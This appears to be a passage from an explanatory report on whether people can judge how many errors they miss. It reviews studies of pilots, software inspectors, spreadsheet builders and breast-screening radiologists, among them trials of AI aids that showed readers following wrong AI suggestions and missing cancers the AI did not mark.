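The pilot study does not show that employers can reduce misses by holding people accountable. When the researchers tried to create accountability experimentally, it made no significant difference. The link appeared only when they later compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), however, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced both kinds of error by making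 students answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Feeling responsible may be a sign that someone checks often, but it doesn't show what share of the errors they find.

### Rejecting good advice

People don't always rely too much on automation. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet et al., 2002) reports three experiments in which nearly 275 students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. The students tended to rely on themselves. They said they thought more highly of automated aids than of human ones, but they were more likely to disregard the automated aids. The researchers suggest that people expect machines to be perfect and so lose faith when they see one make a mistake.

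This is a serious objection to any claim that people simply defer to computers, but it does not make misses less of a concern. A person who overrates her own eyesight will overrule correct alarms, and will also be too sure that she would have spotted anything the machine did not flag. Overconfidence in her own ability can therefore cause misses whether she uses the aid too much or too little.

The two sets of findings may also be less contradictory than they look. Dzindolet's explanation depends on people seeing the machine's mistakes. An operator who checks a false alarm and finds nothing wrong can easily see the mistake, but will notice a silent failure only by catching the problem without help. A system that raises many false alarms may therefore lose its users' trust quickly, while one that misses just as many real problems may keep it. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*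 (2026) uses a simulated drone task to examine how the kind of error that a collision-avoidance aid tends to make affects people's trust in it and dependence on it.

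## Can software reviewers say what share of the defects they found?

Software researchers have asked reviewers a question very close to "What share of the defects did you find?", which the cockpit experiments did not ask about failures. Many software companies have people "inspect" important code before anyone uses it, reading it closely and listing its defects. A manager then decides whether to pass the code or order a second inspection, which would be much easier if inspectors could say accurately what share of the defects they had found.

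Software inspectors usually miss many defects. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found an average of 57% of the defects in code and design documents. Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, puts the share found by software inspectors working alone at 40–60% in *Thinking is Bad* (2008) and at 20–40% in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016).

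### A high correlation

In a 1985 doctoral thesis, Selby compared three ways of finding faults in programs. People read the code, tested the program against its description, or ran tests based on its internal structure. They also estimated what percentage of the faults they had found. El Emam and colleagues quote the thesis's correlation between the estimated and true percentages, which was 0.57 overall and 0.79 among the code readers. *Defect Detection Efficiency A Combined Approach* (2014), which seems to summarise the same research, adds that people who tested the program against its description gave the least accurate estimates.

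These correlations are high for self-assessments. In the perceptual task with about 3,400 people, the correlation between self-ratings and accuracy was 0.03. But a high correlation shows only that people who found more faults tended to give higher estimates, not that the estimates were right. Suppose five reviewers find 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the faults, and estimate that they found 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The correlation is perfect, yet every estimate is 40 percentage points too high, and the fifth reviewer thinks no faults remain when 40% of them do.

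Reviewers' estimates of the share of faults they found can correlate perfectly with the true shares even if the reviewers know nothing about the faults they missed. Suppose several programs contain 10 faults each, and every reviewer assumes that a program of this kind has about 12 and divides the number they found by 12. A reviewer who finds three will say 25%, and one who finds nine will say 75%. The true figures are 30% and 90%.

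This could be one reason why the code readers did best. A code reader has a list of faults she can count, while a tester sees the program fail and may not know how many faults are responsible. Selby attributed the result to code readers being more certain of how effective they had been.

### Thirty engineers at Bosch

In 1998, El Emam and colleagues tested whether self-estimates were good enough to control real inspections, using 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, a German telecommunications company. After some training, each developer worked alone, inspecting one of three modules (sections of a program) from Bosch's systems. The modules were between 375 and 666 lines long. The developers used a one-page checklist of 27 questions, such as whether a calculation could divide by zero.

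For each module, its author or another very experienced developer had planted defects of the kind that testing usually reveals. To keep them realistic, the researchers reused defects that Bosch had previously found. If a participant reported a genuine defect that nobody had planted, the researchers added it to the list. The three modules had 10, 8 and 11 defects in the final count.

After reading the code, the developers estimated what percentage of its defects they had found. The researchers converted each answer into an estimated total number of defects. In their example, an inspector who finds 15 defects and thinks this is 75% of them is estimating a total of 20 (15 ÷ 0.75), with five still in the code. The relative error is the estimated total minus the true total, divided by the true total, so it is negative when the inspector underestimates the total.

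The median relative error was zero, and the middle half of the developers had errors between −0.25 and +0.21. Overestimates and underestimates of the total were about equally common, which is good evidence that reviewers don't always overrate their checking.

Individual developers were less reliable than the median suggests. Half of them had relative errors outside the range −0.25 to +0.21. The estimated total is the number of defects a developer found divided by the share they said they had found, so a developer who found 60% of the defects would have an error of −0.25 if they said 80% and +0.21 if they said about 50%.

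### From the total to the misses

The relative error also understates how far off inspectors are about the number of defects they missed. Suppose the inspector who found 15 defects was working on a module with 27. Her estimated total of 20 gives a relative error of −0.26, which is close to the edge of the middle half at Bosch. But she thinks five defects remain when there are 12, so her estimate of her misses is 58% too low.

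El Emam and colleagues show in an appendix that the relative error in an inspector's estimate is always larger for the missed defects than for the total, as long as she has found at least one defect. She knows how many defects she found, so any error in her estimate of the total is an error about how many she missed. The relative error for the missed defects equals the relative error for the total divided by the true miss rate. The table gives examples for inspectors who all underestimate the total by 25% in code with 100 defects.

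| Defects found | Share she thinks she found | Misses she expects | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 53% | 35 | 60 |
| 60 | 80% | 15 | 40 |
| 70 | 93% | 5 | 30 |
| 75 | 100% | 0 | 25 |

The same relative error is more harmful when the inspector is better, because someone who found 75% of the defects would believe that she had found them all.

### Where the zero might come from

A rough idea of how many defects to expect may have helped the developers. Someone given a few hundred lines of code in a training course could reasonably guess that it contains about ten defects. If everyone had guessed exactly ten, the relative error would have been zero for the module with 10 defects, +0.25 for the one with 8 and −0.09 for the one with 11. The actual medians also showed some overestimation for the module with 8 defects and some underestimation for the one with 11.

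This is only suggestive, because just ten people read each module and the differences between modules were not statistically significant. The wide spread also shows that the developers did not all make the same guess. Still, a shared hunch about the usual number of defects would be enough to bring the median close to zero, and a manager would learn little from it about a module much better or worse than usual.

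The true totals may also be too low, because they include the planted defects and any others that a participant noticed, but not defects that everybody missed. If the module with 10 known defects contained two more, a developer who implied a total of 10 would have a relative error of −0.17 instead of zero. Hidden defects would therefore push the median below zero, towards overconfidence. There may not have been many, since the modules came from software that was already running.

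The correlations in Selby's thesis show that estimates rose with performance, but not whether they were too high. The Bosch study found that estimates were not generally too high, but it leaves open whether developers who found more defects gave higher estimates. If every developer had said "60%" and the typical developer had found about 60%, the median difference between the estimated and actual share would still have been close to zero.

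### Would the estimates improve decisions?

El Emam and colleagues argue that the estimates are good enough to act on. They considered a company that orders a second inspection whenever the estimates suggest that the first found too few defects, or left too many for the length of the code. They compared this policy with never reinspecting, which was close to the usual practice at Bosch, where second inspections were rare. For almost every threshold they tried, decisions based on the estimates were at least as good, and they were far better when the threshold was strict.

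However, never reinspecting is an easy rule to beat when standards are strict. If only one inspection in 30 is good enough for the code to pass, a company that always reinspects will be right 29 times in 30 without using any estimates, and one that never reinspects will be right only once. El Emam and colleagues did not compare the estimates with always reinspecting, so the large improvements at strict thresholds don't show that the developers knew which inspections had gone badly. Thresholds in the middle, where some code should pass and some should not, are more informative.

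### Which technique found the most?

Picking the best of three attempts should be easier than estimating the percentage of defects found in each. Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2024), in *On (Mis)Perceptions of Testing Effectiveness*, gave final-year computer science students in Madrid three short programs, nearly all with seven planted faults. Each student read the code of one program and tested the other two, using a different testing technique for each. The students then said which technique had helped them detect the most defects.

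Of the 23 students who answered, 11 were wrong about which technique had found the most faults for them. On average, the technique they named had found 31 percentage points fewer of the faults than their best one, and in one case the gap was 86 points. When the researchers repeated the study with the following year's students, 19 of 37 were wrong, with an average gap of 25 points.

Someone who picked one of three techniques at random would be wrong up to two-thirds of the time, so the students may have had some idea of how they had done. Vegas and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when answers match the truth no more often than chance and 1 when they always match. The values were 0.25 and 0.19, neither reliably above zero.

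The first study made it hard for students to judge their own testing. The researchers ran each student's tests to score them, but gave the students a different set to run. Students could count the faults they found by reading code, but couldn't see what their own tests would have found. Vegas and colleagues thought this might explain why answers about code reading were somewhat more accurate. In the second study they let students run their own tests, and answers about code reading were still more accurate. Of the 14 students who named code reading as their best technique, 11 were right, compared with 7 of the 23 who named a testing technique. The numbers are small, but the pattern is consistent with Selby's results.

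In the second study, the researchers also planted some faults that a given technique could not reveal. For example, tests based only on the code will not reveal a feature that the programmer forgot to write. Vegas and colleagues suggest that the students judged each technique by how well they thought they had applied it, and did not allow for the faults it could not reveal. The students' answers also agreed weakly with how many defects they had reported, a count that could include false alarms and duplicates.

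A reviewer with a checklist could go wrong in the same way. She may correctly remember answering all 27 questions carefully and conclude that she found nearly every defect. But if no question covers a certain kind of defect, she can miss every example of it.

### Errors in spreadsheets

Like a bug in a program, one wrong formula can spoil a spreadsheet's final result, but people rarely test spreadsheets systematically. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors, and Panko concluded that they were overconfident.

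The students then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, and the detection rate rose to 83%. The groups found no new errors and only combined what their members had already found. If three people each missed 37% of errors at random, all three would miss only 5% of them, and their combined lists would cover 95%. The actual rate of 83% suggests that the students tended to miss the same errors. So when two colleagues have nothing to add to a reviewer's list, that is weaker evidence that the list is complete than it would be if reviewers missed errors at random.

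Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, describes how people can become overconfident when they glance over a spreadsheet to see whether the results look reasonable. If they find a few errors, they feel that they are good at finding errors, and if they find none, they feel that the spreadsheet is clean. Panko argues for this explanation without measuring the effect, but it would explain why people come away confident whatever they find. Some software companies are more cautious and assume that about as many defects remain as the inspectors found. El Emam and colleagues point out that there is no systematic evidence for this rule either.

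The clearest figures on overconfidence concern people who built a spreadsheet themselves. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) describes an experiment in which 35 students, working alone, turned a written description of a company into a two-year income statement. On average, they thought there was an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. When Panko showed one class these results and asked who thought they were among the few who had got it right, well over half raised their hands.

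These students were judging whether they had made any error, not what share they had found, so some of the gap may come from not realising how quickly small risks add up. The students had made errors in 4.6% of their cells. In a spreadsheet of 40 cells with independent errors, that rate gives an 85% chance of at least one error. A student who was 95% sure of each cell would be almost perfectly calibrated about single cells, but should expect an 87% chance of an error somewhere in the spreadsheet. For that chance to be 18%, only about one cell in 200 could be wrong.

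Panko writes that many people make this mistake, believing that a 5% error rate in formulas means only a 15–20% chance of an error in the whole spreadsheet. The students might have made it too, or they might have been far too sure that each cell was right. We can't tell which, because they were asked only about the whole spreadsheet.

Another 45 students built the same spreadsheet in groups of three. They estimated their chance of having made an error at 13%, and 27% of the groups had made one. Their estimate was much closer to the actual error rate than that of the students who worked alone, mainly because the groups made fewer errors. Their error rate was 59 points lower, while their estimate was only 5 points lower. Panko connects this to the "hard-easy effect", a common finding that people's confidence falls only slightly when a task becomes much harder.

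The hard-easy effect might also explain the Bosch result. If people's estimates hardly change with difficulty, they will look accurate when a task is about as hard as they assume and overconfident when it is harder. The Bosch developers might have estimated their detection rates correctly because they could sense how many defects they were missing, or because the modules were about as hard as they assumed. Having them review much harder code would have distinguished the two explanations.

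### The kind of error

A reviewer's estimate also depends on what she counts as an error. Panko estimates that people catch 85–99% of slips such as mistyped numbers, 40–60% of wrong formulas and almost none of the mistakes in the overall design, such as leaving out a cost. If a reviewer corrects several typing slips and assumes she finds other errors just as well, her estimate will be too high.

Detection rates differ widely even within one spreadsheet. Panko describes a 2004 study in which experienced developers looked for 14 errors and none found them all. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught the simplest errors, and fewer than 10% caught the three hardest.

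Planted errors may not have the same mix of types as natural ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) used 97 natural errors, 84% of which were mistakes in planning. Two auditing programs flagged fewer than 1% of them, although such programs had found 50–80% of planted errors in earlier studies. Human inspectors found about half, which is not far below their usual rate for planted errors. So whether errors are planted or natural seems to matter much more for software than for people, at least in spreadsheets.

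Another advantage of the planted defects at Bosch was that the researchers reused old defects, which somebody had already found. Natural code also contains defects that nobody has found, and a reviewer's estimate is supposed to cover those too.

### What separates the good results from the bad?

A few researchers varied one condition. Selby compared techniques, and in a second experiment Panko told some students how many earlier students had made errors in the same task, which modestly reduced their overconfidence. For most other conditions, we can only compare studies that differ in many ways and ask which explanations are plausible.

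The Bosch developers gave their estimates soon after reading a single module. The students in Madrid had to compare three programs they had worked on over three weeks, and could take the weekend to answer. Fresh memories may have helped the developers, but they can't be enough for an accurate estimate, because Panko's students also gave their estimates just after building their spreadsheets.

El Emam and colleagues expected people who read more systematically to give more precise estimates. The study could not test this because every Bosch developer used the same checklist. The Madrid students had 12 hours of training in systematic techniques, and about half still chose the wrong one.

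The best results come from professionals and many of the worst come from students, but expertise may not explain the difference. At Bosch, developers who rated themselves as more experienced did not give significantly more accurate estimates. Panko also cites a 1987 study in which nine highly experienced developers built three spreadsheets each. They were "quite confident" on average, but 63% of the spreadsheets contained errors, and every developer made at least one.

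Familiarity with the particular code may matter more than general experience. The one Bosch developer whose estimate was far off usually wrote software for a different platform, and had found a much larger share of the defects than they claimed. This is only one case, but it suggests that people who know they are reviewing unfamiliar code may become too cautious instead of overconfident.

The most plausible explanation seems to be a good sense of how many defects to expect. A reviewer needs the total to estimate the share she found, and she can't get it from her catches alone. If she finds three defects in a module, the module may be unusually clean or she may have read it badly. Some companies face the same problem when they compare the number of defects found with the historical average. El Emam and colleagues note that this fails if modules differ more than inspections do, because a poor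 inspection of a bad module can find a normal number of defects. A reviewer's instinct for what is normal has the same weakness, and she may have no such instinct for code written by a new colleague or an AI system.

Finally, the Bosch developers had no reason to exaggerate, because they were taking part in a training exercise and no product was waiting for their approval. El Emam and colleagues warn that a team behind schedule may be tempted to overstate how much it found so that the code can pass. They suggest holding inspectors accountable for their estimates, and recommend self-estimates mainly as a starting point for companies that have nothing better. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, repeat the favourable result but say that companies also need objective criteria, such as estimates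 based on how much different inspectors' lists overlap. Without such criteria, a manager can't tell whether an inspector who gives a high estimate found most of the defects or just wanted the code to pass.

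## Do radiologists know how many cancers they miss?

Breast cancer screening produces some of the outside evidence that software managers lack, because many missed cancers are eventually found. In screening mammography, clinics X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms. A radiologist or another trained reader examines the images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If the reader judges the images clear, her next screening is two years later in Norway and three in the UK.

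Fewer than one in 100 women screened has a cancer to find, so the low-prevalence effect is a particular worry. A reader who misses a cancer can learn of it later if a colleague flags the same images or the cancer causes symptoms before the next screening.

### What a second reader finds

In Europe, two people usually read each mammogram, which is called double reading. In the United States, one reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023). In Norway's programme, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or more, they discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman. A third radiologist joins them if they can't agree.

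*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) analysed the records of 487,118 women whom this programme screened between 2006 and 2017. The programme found 3,024 cancers. In 697 of these cases (23%), one of the two radiologists had scored the images as normal. Because only one of the two missed the cancer in each of these cases, the average radiologist missed half that share, or about 12% of the cancers the programme found.

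Dutch figures are very similar. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 screenings, the first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82. So the first readers missed 12% of the 698 cancers they found together. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) reports less disagreement in a London programme, where the two readers differed on 57 of 670 cancers (8.5%). The second reader found 69% of those 57. Second readers in England can often see the first reader's opinion, which may partly explain why they disagreed less.

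A radiologist working alone would not have known about any of these misses. Even with two readers, the figures are only a minimum, because they leave out every cancer that both readers missed.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Some of those cancers are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due. Martiniussen and colleagues counted 911 within two years. In 735 cases, both radiologists had scored the images as normal. In another 117, at least one radiologist had flagged the images, but the discussion that followed ended without a recall. The remaining 59 women had been recalled for tests, which found no cancer.

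Readers' doubts carried some information, but not much. The programme discussed and then dismissed 30,242 examinations, and 117 of these women, about one in 260, developed an interval cancer, compared with about one in 590 women whose images neither reader doubted. The doubtful examinations were 6.5% of those that the programme passed without a recall, and they accounted for only 14% of the interval cancers that followed, so rechecking all of them could not have found the other 86%.

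Some interval cancers are not misses, because the tumour grew quickly after the screening or did not show up on the mammogram at all. Specialists re-examine the screening images to separate these from real misses. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three experienced radiologists did this for 46 interval cancers from Bergen, where the clinic had used a three-dimensional form of mammography.

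| What the old images showed at the site of the cancer | Share of 46 interval cancers |
|---|---|
| Obvious signs, a likely reader error | 17% |
| Subtle signs that would not necessarily justify a recall | 22% |
| Non-specific signs that would not justify a recall | 20% |
| Nothing that would justify a recall | 41% |

The results of other reviews vary widely. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review in which readers had missed between 4% and 40% of interval cancers through error. In *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics*, reviewers could see 59% of 476 British interval cancers on the earlier images, but only 5% had looked suspicious. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* reports that readers had missed 12.9% of interval cancers in one British group and about 20% in the UK programme as a whole.

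The reviewers in Bergen also had an advantage over the original readers, because they knew where each cancer was. A faint shadow looks much more meaningful to someone who knows a tumour grew there. So a radiologist who looks at one of her interval cancers and says nobody could have seen it may be either making excuses or right.

The miss rate depends heavily on the definition of a miss. If every interval cancer counts, the Norwegian programme missed 911 of 3,935 cancers, or 23%. If only 17% of interval cancers were real misses, as in Bergen, the programme missed about 5%. Two radiologists could give these two answers and both be right, so a survey that asked radiologists for their miss rate would first have to define a miss.

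The Norwegian figures also suggest that radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. Each reader missed about 13% of the cancers that the other reader had flagged and the programme later confirmed. If the readers missed cancers independently, both would have missed about 1.7% of all the visible ones, or roughly 50. But both readers passed 735 cases that later became interval cancers. If 17% of those showed obvious signs, both readers missed about 125 visible cancers, more than twice as many as expected by chance. This estimate is rough because the 17% comes from a small study with a different kind of image, but it agrees with Panko's finding that groups of spreadsheet inspectors missed many of the same errors.

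Counting interval cancers also leaves out slow-growing tumours that readers missed but that caused no symptoms before the next screening. In the Norwegian programme, screening found cancer in 2,016 of the women who returned two years later. Both readers had scored the earlier images as normal in 1,650 of these cases. Some of the tumours must have been too small to see the first time, but a programme that counts only interval cancers would not record the rest as misses.

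Radiologists also learn of a miss late, if at all. In the British group of 476, half of the interval cancers appeared more than 722 days after the screening. The typical Norwegian radiologist reads about 3,000 examinations a year, and five or six of the women examined will develop an interval cancer. By the time those cancers appear, she has read thousands of other images. In *Academic Radiology*, Diana Miglioretti and colleagues point out that American radiologists often do not carry out the further tests on women they recall. They therefore have few opportunities to learn what happened to the women they recalled or to those they did not recall.

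### What radiologists believe about their records

Two American surveys compared what radiologists believed about their work with their actual results. The first, *Reality check* (Fenton et al., 2006), matched the answers of 105 radiologists in Washington, Colorado and New Hampshire to 336,128 examinations they had read between 1998 and 2001. These radiologists regularly received more feedback than federal rules required.

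| | Average belief | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended more imaging straight away | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| Recommended a follow-up after a short interval | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Recommended a biopsy or a surgeon's opinion straight away | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Recommended biopsies that found cancer | 18.3% | 27.6% |

The first three rows are shares of all examinations, and the last is a share of the biopsies that the radiologists recommended. The radiologists' estimates were roughly right for the most common step but badly wrong for the rare ones. They overestimated how often they recommended an immediate biopsy by a factor of about five. Perhaps these cases were more memorable, or people are reluctant to write down a figure as small as 0.6%.

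The radiologists also underestimated how often their biopsy recommendations led to a cancer diagnosis. They thought fewer than one in five did, when the true figure was more than one in four. So this survey doesn't support the idea that experts always overrate their work.

The second survey, by the biostatistician Andrea Cook and colleagues, was less flattering. *Are rads overconfident in their mammography skills?* (Yee, 2012) reports that the survey compared 174 radiologists' answers with their results from 2005 and 2006. Most accurately estimated how many women they recalled (78%) and how many cancers they detected (74%). Only 26% accurately estimated the share of their biopsy recommendations that led to a cancer diagnosis, and only 19% accurately estimated their false-positive rate, or how often they recalled women who had no cancer.

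In this field, "cancer detection rate" means the number of cancers found per 1,000 examinations, not the share of cancers found, so the 74% is not evidence that most radiologists know how many cancers they miss. Suppose two radiologists each find five cancers per 1,000 examinations. The first one's patients had 5.5 cancers per 1,000, so she missed 9% of them. The second one's patients had seven per 1,000, so she missed 29%. Both can state their cancer detection rate correctly without knowing which of them misses more.

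A radiologist can also estimate their own detection rate well by repeating a published average. AuntMinnie's *How well do radiologists hew to screening benchmarks?* gives an American average of 5.1 cancers found per 1,000 examinations between 2007 and 2013. A radiologist whose own rate was close to average could give that number and be about right.

Neither survey compared radiologists' estimates of their miss rates with their actual miss rates. Fenton's measures all concern women whom radiologists flagged, and Cook's concern the cancers radiologists found and the women they recalled. The surveys are good evidence that professionals who receive feedback can still be wrong about their own records, but they don't show whether radiologists overestimate or underestimate how many cancers they miss.

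Radiologists seem to be a little more accurate when they compare themselves with colleagues. In Cook's survey, 72% said that their cancer detection rate was similar to that of their peers and 23% said that it was higher, so at most about 5% thought it was lower. Many of those who answered "similar" may have been right, but far more of the rest rated themselves above their peers than below them.

Cook's survey found little evidence that audit reports, experience or specialist training made radiologists' estimates more accurate, though the researchers had expected all three to help. Of the radiologists surveyed, 96% said they received audit reports. An audit may also leave out missed cancers. AuntMinnie's *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured* describes one set of criteria based on a radiologist's cancer detection rate, recall rate and the share of recalled women who have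 cancer, all of which a hospital can calculate without knowing about any missed cancers.

Even with complete records, an individual radiologist would learn little about her miss rate for a long time. The American benchmarks include 0.8 missed cancers per 1,000 examinations. A radiologist who reads 1,000 a year would, on average, find about 25 cancers and miss four over five years. If she missed two or seven instead, the difference could easily be luck. So a radiologist may be unable to say what share of cancers she misses because she has had too few cases, not because she lacks insight.

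Some evidence suggests that confidence in single decisions is informative. AuntMinnie's *Confidence boosts mammography interpretation accuracy* describes a 2012 study by Berta Geller and colleagues, in which radiologists who were more confident, both in general and about particular examinations, had a higher positive predictive value, meaning that when they flagged an image, there was more often a cancer. This result concerns only what radiologists flagged, and the laboratory research also found confidence more informative after "present" than after "absent". The study does not show that radiologists were less sure about the images in which they had missed a cancer.

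### When the second reader knows the first opinion

A second reader can reveal a colleague's misses only by disagreeing with her, and she may be less willing to disagree if she has seen what her colleague decided. English screening centres differ on this. Some hide the first opinion ("blinded" reading) and others show it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two practices in the records of 1,119,191 women. This is how often second readers recalled a woman at her first screening:

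| First reader's decision | First opinion hidden | First opinion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Second readers copied some of their colleagues' recalls. In England, a disagreement goes to a third reader or a group, which can decide that a recall is unnecessary, so a copied recall can skip that step. But second readers who could see that a colleague had judged the images normal were just as likely to recall the woman as those who couldn't see the colleague's opinion. The share of cancers found was also almost the same, at 82.4% with the first opinion hidden and 82.6% with it visible.

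One reason may be that a second reader learns little from seeing a first reader's "no recall" decision, because first readers make that decision for about 95% of women.

A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, points the other way. The detection rate was 83.1% when the first opinion was hidden from the second reader and 75.5% when it was visible. Interval cancers were also less common when it was hidden, at 1.5 per 1,000 screenings against 2.1. The results may differ from England's because every disagreement in the Dutch programme led to a recall, so a second reader could send a woman for tests without anyone else agreeing. In England, a disagreement only led to another opinion. Dutch readers may therefore have been more reluctant to contradict a colleague who had judged a mammogram normal, although neither study tested this explanation.

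The English comparison was not an experiment, and the centres probably differed in other ways. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though the second reader had not yet given an opinion that could influence them. It is therefore less certain that blinding had no effect on misses than the huge number of women suggests.

Whether second readers agree with the first reader also seems to depend on who that reader is. De Vries and colleagues studied 83,265 examinations by 11 readers in the north-east of Scotland, where second readers don't see the first opinion unless they choose to. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves and less often with less experienced ones (a correlation of −0.40 between agreement and the second reader's advantage in experience). Pairs that agreed more did not find measurably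 fewer cancers, but there were too few interval cancers to analyse by pair, so the researchers could not check directly whether these pairs missed more.

A manager should not count a junior reader's agreement with a senior reader as a second clear result. The junior reader may have formed the same view independently, or she may have seen the senior reader's answer and found no reason to contradict it. Neither the manager nor the senior reader can tell which happened, and the senior reader may take the agreement as a sign that she missed nothing.

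### Wrong advice from an AI

Radiologists who use software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram also see another opinion before they decide. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when that opinion is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

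| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists failed to correct many of the AI's errors, giving a wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. A wrong rating is not necessarily a missed cancer, because it can also be too high. The groups differed most clearly on suggestions that were too high, which inexperienced radiologists followed much more readily than the others did. Because the comparison is between good and bad advice, it does not show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without advice.

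The researchers also recorded how confident the radiologists were in their ratings. For oversight, it would be useful to know whether their confidence fell when the suggestion was wrong, but the headline results are about accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the accuracy figures can't be applied directly to ordinary practice because the system was simulated.

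Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how a real commercial AI system affected the number of cancers that readers missed. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without help, then read them again six weeks later with the AI's marks. The set contained 40 cancers, including 14 that the researchers chose because the AI had missed them. The median reader found 71% of those 14 (about ten) alone but only 39% (five or six) with the AI, even though it was their second look at the same images.

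On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers also paused to look at a spot less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without the AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less thoroughly when the AI failed to highlight the right area. A reader is unlikely to notice such a small change in her own behaviour, so she would probably report that she had searched as carefully as usual.

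Trust in the AI may not be the whole explanation. Among 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, readers correctly passed 21% without its help and 39% with it. So with the AI, they recalled fewer women both when it had missed a cancer and when it had raised a false alarm. The same pattern would appear if readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. Every reader worked without the AI first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading the images again. Having half of the readers start with the AI would help separate the two.

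The experiments suggest that experience helps readers more when the AI flags something harmless than when it fails to flag a cancer or other abnormality. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without an AI that sometimes flagged harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Taib's readers were also experienced and resisted the false alarms, but they found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had not marked. This may be because a mark gives the reader something to examine and reject, which may also explain why training helped Skitka's students only against wrong instructions.

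Readers can still do better with AI overall. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports a study in which AI made radiologists more accurate and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas. In Taib's test, the researchers chose the cancers so that the AI had missed 35% of them. Suppose instead that an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and that readers' detection rate on those 10 falls from 71% to 39%. Readers would then miss about three more cancers. If the AI's marks help them find four more of the other 90, they will still find more cancers overall. But a larger share of the cancers they miss will be ones the AI missed too, and they will have had no warning about those.

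### AI in place of some second readers

Trials in real screening programmes can show whether the gains outweigh the losses. The largest body of evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software sent some examinations to one radiologist and others to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

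*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its target of showing that AI was not more than 20% worse, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the known cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and the two groups had the same rate of false alarms.

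The real miss rates were probably higher than the 19.5% and 26.2% that these percentages suggest. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, which makes it possible to estimate the number of cancers.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
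| Known cancers | 420 | 355 |

The women were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet the AI group had 65 more known cancers, with 76 more found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the difference may be luck. The rest is most likely because women in the other group had similar tumours that the two readers missed and that had not caused symptoms by the end of the follow-up. Some of these tumours might never have caused harm. But if both groups had about 420 cancers, double reading found only 62% of them, and even a radiologist who had learned about every interval cancer would have estimated 74%.

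The trial measured how well radiologists and the AI performed together, but not what the radiologists believed about that performance. It can't show whether radiologists became less watchful when the AI marked nothing, because the cancers the AI helped them find could have offset any they missed as a result.

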